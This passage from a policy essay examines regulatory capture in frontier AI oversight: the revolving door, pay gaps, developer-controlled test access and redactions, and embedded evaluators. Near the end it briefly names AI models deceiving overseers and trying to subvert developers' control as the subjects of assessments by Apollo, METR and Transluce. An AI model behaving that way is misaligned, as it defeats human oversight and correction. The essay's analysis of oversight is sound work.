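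### A survey of Dutch supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan (2014) tried to measure the identity route to capture in *I just cannot get you out of my head*. They sent an anonymous questionnaire to everyone who supervised financial firms at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch markets authority, and analysed 254 responses. Supervisors rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". The average was 3.2, so the typical supervisor mildly disagreed. The supervisors also rated their own performance as they thought their boss would rate it, and the average was 6.1.

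Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with it somewhat more. Those who identified with it more rated their own performance lower, after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how strongly people identified with their employer and their profession. An increase of one standard deviation in identification with finance was associated with a rating 0.17 standard deviations lower, or about 0.12 points on the seven-point scale. The figures imply that the same increase went with a drop of 0.37 standard deviations among people who identified weakly with being a supervisor, and almost none among those who identified strongly.

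The result is fragile because it appears only after adjustment. Without the adjustments, the correlation is −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adjusting is defensible, since people who identify with one group tend to identify with others, and supervisors who were proud of their profession rated themselves higher.

A bigger problem is that the survey did not measure leniency. It asked whether supervisors did their assigned duties well in their boss's view, and a boss who shared the industry's outlook might think highly of a lenient supervisor. The study is therefore fair evidence that people bring an industry's identity into an agency, but much weaker evidence that this changes how they treat banks.

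Veltrop and de Haan also doubt that rotating staff would help, since they say identification with the industry does not depend on how long someone has been a supervisor. But in their own regression, longer-serving supervisors identified with the industry slightly more, with a coefficient of 0.14 that is significant at the 5 per cent level. Daily contact could explain this, or people who like the industry may stay longer in jobs that deal with it.

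### Inside the New York Fed

Two unusually candid records show how deference looks from inside an agency. One dates from 2009, when the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why the New York Fed had failed to see the crisis coming. Beim and eight senior staff interviewed dozens of employees, with no subject off limits. His confidential 27-page report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses and a search for consensus that watered down their findings. Some employees thought supervisors showed banks "excessive deference". One reported seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officials asked Beim to remove that remark, and he refused.

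The other record is about 46 hours of secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, a lawyer the New York Fed hired in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs. ProPublica published an account of them in 2014. In January 2012 her team learned that Goldman would receive about $40 million for temporarily holding some shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which made Santander look better capitalised. Michael Silva, who led the team, called the deal "legal but shady". The contract seemed to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the Fed, but the examiners let the matter drop when a Goldman executive said the clause was only there for the firm's own benefit. One examiner then worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future, although the law required it to answer the Fed's questions.

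Segarra later concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Silva spent 40 minutes trying to talk her out of that conclusion, pointing to a passage in Goldman's code of conduct, and fired her a week later. Two compliance experts ProPublica consulted agreed that the code fell short of the Fed's guidance. The New York Fed said it fired her purely for her performance, and some colleagues had found her abrasive. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on its merits.

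The recordings are good evidence of deference in at least one team at one bank, but weaker evidence of its cause. Silva does not seem to have adopted Goldman's outlook. He disliked its Santander deal and complained that its executives "weren't thinking as Americans" during the crisis. He backed off the deal after the Fed's general counsel warned him against asserting powers the Fed did not have. He also told his team that he had vomited during the panic of 2008 and never wanted to come close to that again. Legal caution and fear of another crash can make an official deferential even if he does not admire bankers. Beim's interviews have a similar limit, because a culture of not contradicting one's boss would weaken findings against any bank, whatever its examiners thought of the industry.

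### Borrowed words and shared circles in AI

Kwak expected cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble people in the industry, socialize with them, admire them, share some public purpose with them and face difficult technical questions. Frontier AI seems to fit this description well. Government testers and company researchers often come from the same university departments, read the same papers and go to the same conferences. Many on both sides think of themselves as working on AI safety, so a tester may feel closer to a safety researcher at a developer than to a consumer lawyer in another part of government. But no survey like the Dutch one appears to exist for officials who work on AI.

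The evidence of a shared vocabulary is clearer. The risk-management documents developers write under the EU's Code of Practice are known as frontier safety frameworks. They usually contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to give a novice real help with making a biological weapon. Anthropic published an early framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would each publish one. By the end of 2025, a California law, SB 53, called for them too.

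This way of thinking focuses attention on whether a model has crossed a threshold, often one set by its developer. A consumer lawyer might ask instead who pays when the product hurts people, and a competition lawyer might ask who controls it. Officials who learn the subject through frameworks may never ask these questions. Still, regulators can use a company's format and set stricter limits, just as tax authorities use companies' accounting terms without taking their tax returns at face value.

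Not all the risk categories started with the companies. Governments worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks long before language models existed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reproduces the text of the commitments that companies made in 2023. They covered both of these risks, as well as models that copy themselves or control physical systems, and "bias and discrimination". The EU's Code singles out four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The omission of discrimination could reflect the developers' priorities, but other parts of the AI Act already deal with it.

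Fellowships are another way for an outlook to enter government. Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation known for funding work on catastrophic AI risk, to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Later that year it reported that a scientific association was placing AI fellows in Senate offices with money from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. The offices gained expertise they might not have been able to afford.

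A fellowship programme can influence policy without any instructions from its funder, by choosing people who already find certain questions important. These fellows then decide which memos to write and whom to invite to a briefing. To establish that a fellowship changed anything, one would have to compare offices that had a fellow with similar offices that applied for one and didn't get one.

### Two opposite accusations

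Critics who think officials have absorbed the developers' outlook disagree about what that outlook is. Some say it is a preoccupation with catastrophe. They argue that a company gains from describing the danger as something future models might do, because this makes its product sound powerful and costs it little today. The company also knows more than anyone about how to test for such dangers, so it becomes the natural adviser. Addressing harms that already have victims, such as those from biased hiring software or voice-cloning fraud, would require compensation and changes to products on sale now. A public body has few experts, and those it assigns to biological weapons can't also study hiring software. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

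Ministers made that choice openly, though, and other British regulators deal with discrimination. Many scientists with no stake in the companies also worry about catastrophe. When Californian legislators responded to that worry in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed binding rules, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which suggests that fear of catastrophe does not simply serve the industry.

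Other critics say that officials have absorbed the belief that regulation stifles innovation. Abiri (2025) writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that since 2022 many policymakers have embraced the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a complete reversal in the US federal stance and a growing chill in the EU. Such a belief could spread easily because companies can tell officials immediately what a rule would cost them, while the accidents it prevents go unseen. If AI is a race between countries, every safeguard also seems to help a rival. Officials in such a race can see themselves as guardians of a national industry, a flattering role that is another example of Kwak's identity route.

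Abiri thinks the belief is wrong even on its own terms, because the security risks of AI call for stronger rules. But regulation does sometimes keep useful products off the market, as Stigler's followers documented over decades, and politicians win elections by promising less of it, so an official can hold this view without getting it from a developer.

Both accusations rely too much on officials' agreement with industry, which is not enough to show capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. Developers also disagree about catastrophic risk, so an official will sound like one company or another whether they take it seriously or dismiss it.

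### Safety as a reason to wait

The two outlooks can also support the same policy. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how companies can use protective technology and the language of safety to limit oversight. They distinguish between avoiding existing law and shaping future law. For instance, a messaging company that uses end-to-end encryption protects its users' privacy and also spares itself the burden of answering official requests for their messages. Google told the EU that privacy-enhancing technology deserved priority, and that using it would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets.

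A company can try to shape future law by arguing that the science of safety is too young to legislate on. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that it should help to develop "nascent" methods of evaluating risk. Anthropic wrote of SB 1047 that the immaturity of the field was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that such statements steer governments towards voluntary commitments and establish the companies as the technical authorities. An official who accepts the companies' argument can take catastrophic risk seriously and still conclude that the law should wait.

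Yew and Judge identify a convenient argument, but they do not establish whether officials adopted it because companies made it, or whether the companies were insincere. Anthropic later judged that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. Yew and Judge themselves accept that the technologies may protect people as advertised.

The premise was also true, since methods for testing AI models were immature in 2023 and 2024, but waiting doesn't clearly follow from it. Poor tests could equally justify a law giving outside researchers access to models so that they can develop better tests, or more caution about releasing models that nobody can test properly. A regulator that has thought independently will have considered these alternatives, even if it decides to wait.

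### Telling persuasion from capture

The main difficulty with cognitive capture is that the belief officials share with the industry may be correct. If a developer persuades an official of something true, and good policy follows, there is no capture under either definition used so far. The official's reasons for believing it still matter, because someone who trusts a company too much will also accept its claims when they are wrong.

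A small calculation makes the difference clearer. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is safe, and its developer then declares it safe. Developers, let us say, declare 90 per cent of safe models safe, but also 60 per cent of unsafe ones. The official should now put the chance that the model is safe at

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

If the official likes and admires the developer's staff, and so assumes that they would call only 10 per cent of unsafe models safe, the same declaration raises the figure to 0.9. The move from 0.5 to 0.6 is persuasion, but the extra 0.3 comes from misplaced trust, whether or not the model turns out to be safe. We would therefore like to measure how much weight officials give a source compared with how reliable it has been. This requires a record of past declarations and their outcomes, which an agency could keep.

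A simpler test for capture is to ask officials to make the best case against their own view, in terms their opponents would accept, and to say what evidence would change their minds. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told a Federal Reserve conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and Fed policy did not change. Rejecting his argument doesn't show capture, because most warnings of disaster are wrong. It would have been more worrying if the officials couldn't explain his reasoning or say what would have convinced them. The test is better at detecting ignorance of the other side than bias, since a practised official can recite an argument without having weighed it.

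What officials read can also suggest whether they have adopted the industry's outlook. Tran and colleagues mention a finding that only 5 per cent of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both political sides. If an AI agency's reports cited almost nothing that critics of the developers considered important, its staff would probably have trouble stating the critics' case.

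An agency could also test whether contact with developers or evidence shapes its testers' views by assigning testers to developers at random. After six months, it could give all of them the same anonymised test results, some from the developer they had worked with and some from others. If testers were consistently more lenient towards models they recognised as their own developer's, contact would be the likely cause, because everyone had seen the same evidence. If they became more lenient towards all models, the agency would need a comparison group of testers who had stayed in the office.

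Without such an experiment, people have to rely on timing. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute and declared that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Less than a year later the administration gave the same body the job of reviewing models, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes. At the time, the National Security Agency was using a powerful new model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products. Officials may have changed their position because of what the new model could do, or because a striking new model brings them into closer contact with the company that made it. The timing fits either explanation. It would be a clearer sign that officials were following the evidence if they changed their minds just as quickly over findings that developers wanted to play down.

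## Hiring from, and losing staff to, AI companies

A government tester may have recently worked for the AI developer whose models they test, or may soon leave to work there. Economists call this movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates the revolving door. The bodies that oversee frontier AI can hardly avoid it, because so few people know how to test the most capable models. How much harm it does depends largely on what companies want from the officials they hire.

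### What a future employer rewards

According to the "rent-seeking" theory, officials go easy on companies that might hire them. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a future job is one of the favours a firm can offer in exchange for an official's silence. No agreement is necessary, though, since an official may simply avoid annoying a likely employer. If the theory is right, officials who later join the industry should have been more lenient than their colleagues, especially towards the firm that hired them. Fewer officials should also move to the industry when enforcement is strict, because strict officials will have hurt their chances of being hired.

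The "human capital" theory predicts the opposite. Companies hire former officials because they understand the rules and are good at their work, so an official who wants an offer has reason to master the subject and win difficult cases. If the theory is right, officials who later leave for companies should have been tougher regulators than those who stay.

In a variant of this theory, officials have a reason to make rules complicated if employers pay more for knowledge of complicated rules. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, call this "regulatory schooling". It predicts that more people join and leave a regulator when it is most active, because they come to learn the new rules and leave to sell that knowledge. Needlessly complex rules would then harm the public even if officials were not lenient.

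Economists also disagree about recruits from industry. These recruits bring knowledge that the agency would otherwise have to take on trust from the companies, but they may also have old friends in the industry and share its outlook.

### A million patent applications

The best evidence for rent-seeking comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million decisions on patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Nearly all these firms were law firms that file applications for inventors.

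The two economists describe an examiner's decision as

y = θx + η + ε,

where y is the protection that the examiner grants, x is how much the examiner wants to work for the firm, and η and ε together are the protection that the examiner thinks the firm should get. Capture, in their terms, means that θ is greater than zero, so that wanting the job increases the protection. The difficulty is that η may be related to x. An examiner who is impressed by a firm's applications may approve more of them and also want to work there, even if θ is zero.

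Several features of the study reduce this problem. The office allocates applications roughly at random within small specialist units, so examiners can't pick easy cases from firms they like. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared each examiner's decisions on different firms, which removes the effect of examiners who are generous to everyone. They found that examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

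Firms that might have hired the examiner but didn't also benefited. Examiners who left granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to other firms in the same postcode as their eventual employer. The main effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who left had also been more generous to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern. Examiners had chosen their universities before they saw any applications, so this result can't come from their discovering good firms through their work.

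This leniency seems to have harmed the public. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of quality.

This is strong evidence that job prospects affected decisions, but it does not show that any firm asked for a favour. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding, or even a social norm, would produce the same pattern. The figures alone therefore can't establish the intent that Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

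### Securities lawyers and bank supervisors

At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), job prospects seem to have had the opposite effect. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent later left for private law firms, many of which defend companies against the SEC.

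The study measured toughness in three ways: the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who left for law firms had won higher damages, in cases that involved damages, but did not differ from their colleagues on the other two measures. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms specialising in SEC cases. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on the researchers' scale of specialisation was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

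On some measures, however, lawyers bound for specialist firms were weaker enforcers if they worked in Washington, close to the agency's leaders, or if their future firm employed many former SEC staff. Connections may be worth more than skill in both situations, so rent-seeking could explain these exceptions even if human capital explains the average result.

The study's largest gap is the cases that the SEC never brought, where an official could most safely do a favour. The agency does not publish the names of companies that it investigated but did not pursue. deHaan and colleagues tried to test for such favours indirectly, using cases with heavy newspaper coverage. They reasoned that lawyers would struggle to drop these cases, so any leniency should show up in the charges, but they found no sign of it. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg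 of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, did not dispute the findings but said that no single study could track every way in which the revolving door might affect the agency.

The researchers also compared recruits from private law firms with other lawyers, using a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairings. The recruits did not get systematically softer or tougher results. This is mildly reassuring about hiring from industry, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference.

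Lucca and colleagues collected about 35,000 CVs of current and former US bank regulators from a professional networking site. They compared moves into and out of the agencies with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop a practice or the withdrawal of deposit insurance, in each state and year. When enforcement was strict, more people joined the regulators and more left for private jobs. This result counts against rent-seeking, which predicts fewer departures at such times, and fits regulatory schooling better.

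The three economists rightly call their test "admittedly naïve", because it doesn't look at individual decisions. Banks in trouble with a regulator need staff who understand regulators, and in a strict year they might hire lenient officials as readily as strict ones. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found something similar across American companies, which appointed 10.3 to 28.9 per cent more former regulators after a large (one standard deviation) rise in the restrictiveness of the rules that applied to them. The companies could have hired them for expertise, influence or both.

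The CVs are more informative about retention. Of those who started work at a bank regulator in 1988, 88 per cent stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. People with more education tended to leave sooner. Some of the decline may not be real, since people who spent only a year at an agency in 1988 may no longer list it. But if the trend is even partly real, agencies were losing their most qualified people faster well before AI companies began to compete for them.

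### Why the studies disagree

Officials in these studies had different amounts of discretion. A junior patent examiner decides almost alone, because supervisors are busy and usually sign whatever they are given. An SEC lawyer working on a court case has less discretion, because colleagues, the judge and the other side can all follow the work.

Leniency is also harder to see in a patent office than at the SEC, because hardly anybody notices one patent that should have been narrower. The damages in an SEC case are public, and the defence lawyers see first-hand how well the SEC's lawyers fight. A firm that defends companies against the SEC therefore has a good reason to hire an SEC lawyer who has just beaten it.

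The prospect of a job can influence only the decisions an official makes while hoping for it. Many patent examiners leave after a few years, and throughout that time they correspond with the firms most likely to hire them. An SEC lawyer, by contrast, may join a firm that had nothing to do with the lawyer's cases.

The studies could even all be right, because they make different comparisons. Suppose that AI testers who later leave for a developer find 12 serious problems in a typical model, while testers who stay find 10. But on models from the company that later hires them, the leavers report only 8. If a fifth of the models they test come from that company, their average is

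(4 × 12 + 8) / 5 = 11.2.

A study that compared testers who left with those who stayed, as the SEC study did, would find that the leavers were tougher. But if it compared each tester's reports on different companies, as the patent study did, it would find that the leavers were softer on the company that later hired them. The public would get better testing from the leavers overall, but worse testing of that company's models.

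Nobody seems to have studied testers of AI models in this way, so we can only compare them with SEC staff and patent examiners. A tester who finds a way round a model's safeguards is more like SEC staff, because the work shows the skill that developers pay for and anyone with access to the model can check the result. A tester who doesn't look very hard, or who calls an ambiguous result inconclusive, is more like a patent examiner, because there is no evidence of it afterwards. Publishing research should encourage testers to be strict because it lets other people see good work, so it is a bad sign that CAISSI, the US testing centre, has stopped doing so, as ABC News reported in November 2026.

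Testers also have far fewer possible employers than patent examiners. Hundreds of law firms file patents, so an examiner's leniency towards any one of them may not lead to a job. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and nearly every model a tester examines comes from one of them.

### The pay gap

Governments pay AI specialists well by government standards. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* offered £85,000 to £135,000 a year. Ordinary civil service pay scales don't go that high, so the institute adds a "technical talent allowance". IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* lists a more junior post at £65,000 to £75,000, of which only £35,720 was base salary.

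The EU AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, with little tax to pay. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that technical staff at the leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million a year including shares and bonuses, and that a few received hundreds of millions. US law caps most federal salaries at a little under $200,000. CAISI's annual budget would pay about ten people $1 million each.

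These pay gaps are much wider than the one facing patent examiners. If a tester earning $120,000 could earn $1 million at a developer, raising the chance of an offer by one percentage point would be worth $8,800 in expected first-year pay (0.01 × $880,000). For an examiner earning $104,000 who could start at $160,000 as a patent attorney, the same increase would be worth $560.

Higher pay at AI companies gives testers more reason to be lenient if developers prefer to hire lenient testers, and more reason to be rigorous if developers prefer those who find the most serious flaws. Pay affects recruitment more directly. The EU AI Office was still looking for a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser in 2025, months after applications for the adviser's post had closed.

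People who accept a large pay cut to work for a government presumably care about the work, so some of them may be harder to hire away than one would expect from the figures.

By 2026 the Office had grown to 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announced about 40 openings for contract staff during 2027, mostly dependent on budgets that had not yet been agreed. Contract staff can generally work for EU institutions for no more than six years, according to the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026). Many of the people who learn to enforce the AI Act will therefore have to find other jobs, and the companies subject to the Act are obvious places to look.

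### Who has moved, and what they owned

Several senior people have moved from AI developers to government. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at UK AISI, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The EU AI Office recruited Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI, so public bodies compete for staff with one another as well as with companies.

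People have also moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year.

We can't tell from a list of prominent names how common such moves are, or whether they changed any decision. Lucca and colleagues' method would work well for AI researchers, who tend to keep their CVs online, but the agencies are only a few years old and have small staffs, which limits the data.

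Officials recruited from developers may also own shares in them, because developers pay partly in shares. An official who hopes for a job at a developer might gain by being strict, but one who owns its shares can only lose by publishing bad news about it. If an official holds $2 million in shares, a finding that lowers the company's value by 1 per cent costs them $20,000. The same official might gain from bad news about a rival developer.

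Under American law, it is a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that they know could affect their own financial interests or those of their spouse or minor children, unless an exemption or waiver applies. The exemption for small holdings in listed companies doesn't cover shares in a private developer. A recruit to a testing body who holds such shares must therefore usually sell them or stay away from that company's models. If the company is one of only three or four that matter, a recruit who keeps the shares will miss much of the job.

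The rules on jobs are looser. For a year after leaving a company, US officials should normally stay out of specific matters in which it is a party, unless their agency authorises them to take part. Officials who are negotiating for a job with a company must stay out of matters that affect it. Former officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially. But these rules generally allow a tester to evaluate a developer's model in March, apply for a job there in May and start in July, as long as the tester does not then represent the company before the government on that evaluation. The patent study suggests that the hope of a job can affect decisions long before negotiations begin.

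EU rules are broader. Staff must tell their institution about any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in the previous three years and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. However, a ban on joining developers could deter talented people from entering public service. Tabakovic and Wollmann, despite their findings, warn that limits on later jobs can have this effect.

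### A director for four days

In April 2026 the US government appointed Collin Burns, who had recently been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as director of its testing centre, then still called CAISI. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said that officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, and that some senior White House figures had not known beforehand that he had been selected.

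Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War had declared it a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department gave a much blander account of the appointment. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a department official who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction while he was still completing the formalities.

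The Associated Press later confirmed that the centre's director had been hired and fired within days. The reported reason for the firing depends on the Post's sources, though it fits the circumstances. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also thought Burns had lost the job because of the Anthropic connection. He said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job.

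If that is right, Burns had already dealt with the most serious conflict of interest. The remaining concern had some basis. That summer the Commerce Department led technical talks with Anthropic during a confrontation over its models, as Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes. A director who had so recently left the company would probably have needed special permission to take part. But an agency can keep its director and appoint a deputy to handle matters involving that company.

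The department instead chose Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. Collins noted in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026) that nobody had given a reason, while a Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but by November the head of NIST was still filling in.

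We can learn little from Fall's short tenure about whether a director needs to have worked for a developer. He had managed large scientific programmes, and there is no evidence that he left because he lacked technical knowledge. The harm from removing Burns is clearer, because the centre lost someone who knew from the inside how two frontier developers build and test their models. His removal may also deter other researchers who are considering selling shares to join the centre.

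By the Post's account, politicians controlled who the agency could hire from industry, and they objected to a particular company. This also complicates the usual worry that the revolving door gives companies too much influence. A general rule against recent industry employment would have excluded people from every developer, but an objection only to companies out of favour could leave an agency staffed by people from favoured companies, or by people who have learned not to offend the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

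## Testing and auditing by the developer's permission

Even a public testing body that recruits well can't test a model without access to it. Most frontier models run only on servers that their developers control, so outsiders usually test them on terms the developer has accepted. Of the three public bodies described earlier, only the EU AI Office has the legal power to demand access.

### From request to publication

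Before releasing a model, a developer saves many versions of it, called checkpoints, and decides which ones outsiders may test. Until recently, outsiders often got only the last checkpoint, shortly before launch. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company that built it, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model.

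Some developers now share earlier versions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside testers, including the US and UK institutes, had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates, but the company still chose the checkpoints.

The developer also decides how long the testers have. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some of OpenAI's testers had recently been given only days, compared with months for GPT-4. A short test favours the developer even if nobody interferes with it. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and a team has a 10 per cent chance of finding it on any given day. The chance that the team will still have missed it is 59 per cent (0.9⁵) after five days and 4 per cent after thirty. A report that testers found nothing therefore means little unless it also states how long they had.

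Access also varies in depth. Through the ordinary interface, a tester sees only a model's answers. A tester learns more from the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), the records of what the model did during training, and the opinions of the people who built it. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

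The developer usually reads the report before publication and can ask for cuts. It may have good reasons, since a report could contain trade secrets or instructions that help an attacker. But readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph held a trade secret or the best evidence of danger. To address this, METR publishes a statement about the cuts. In its report on the four companies, METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of an Anthropic risk report. METR could draw on five passages that the public version left out, and it tried to mark where such evidence had influenced its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's account of the cuts, but they no longer rely only on the developer's.

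### Governments that have to ask

The American and British testing bodies get access to models through voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic giving it access to major new models before and after release. The British government thought it had secured similar access at its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but Politico reported the following April that most of the leading companies had not let the British institute test models before release.

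Companies have their own reasons to cooperate. Governments know things about nuclear and biological weapons that a company can't lawfully find out, and a developer can cite a government test when customers ask about safety.

In the United States, developers are also under more pressure to cooperate than "voluntary" suggests. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. A developer that can expect this treatment has good reason to keep government testers happy. But this leverage depends on who is in the White House and which companies they like, as Burns's four days as director suggest. It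 also doesn't help the British institute, which has no such powers.

### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. Both companies have since given outsiders access, but on rather different terms.

Anthropic went first in October, when six METR employees started work in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can't veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out its criteria for evaluators, including expertise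 and independence. For example, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic itself decides whether an evaluator meets them.

Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, while a bank can't remove its examiners. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself.

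That is a fair objection to calling METR a supervisor, but a weaker objection to involving METR at all. Without METR, Anthropic's critics would know less about the company. And even the New York Fed's examiners stopped pressing Goldman Sachs about the Santander deal, though Goldman could not dismiss them.

OpenAI announced its own scheme in November, with four assessors. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

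Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms:

- **Time and models.** The team has six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally.
- **People.** OpenAI must approve each member of the team.
- **Further access.** Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
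- **Money.** Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.
- **Publication.** OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version.

The rule on internal-only models is the most troubling of these because it hides from the public the models that only an embedded assessor can access. If the team finds that an unreleased model deceives its users, the finding will go to the board committee but stay hidden from the public at least until OpenAI releases the model.

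Apollo's team of six has four months. It can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. So an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly probably won't go to Apollo.

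None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages either, as one safety researcher complained to NPR. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The terms offer some protection. OpenAI can't demand cuts from Apollo's reports just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts limit its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. It discourages developers from refusing access because the refusal becomes public, but a developer willing to accept some public criticism can still refuse.

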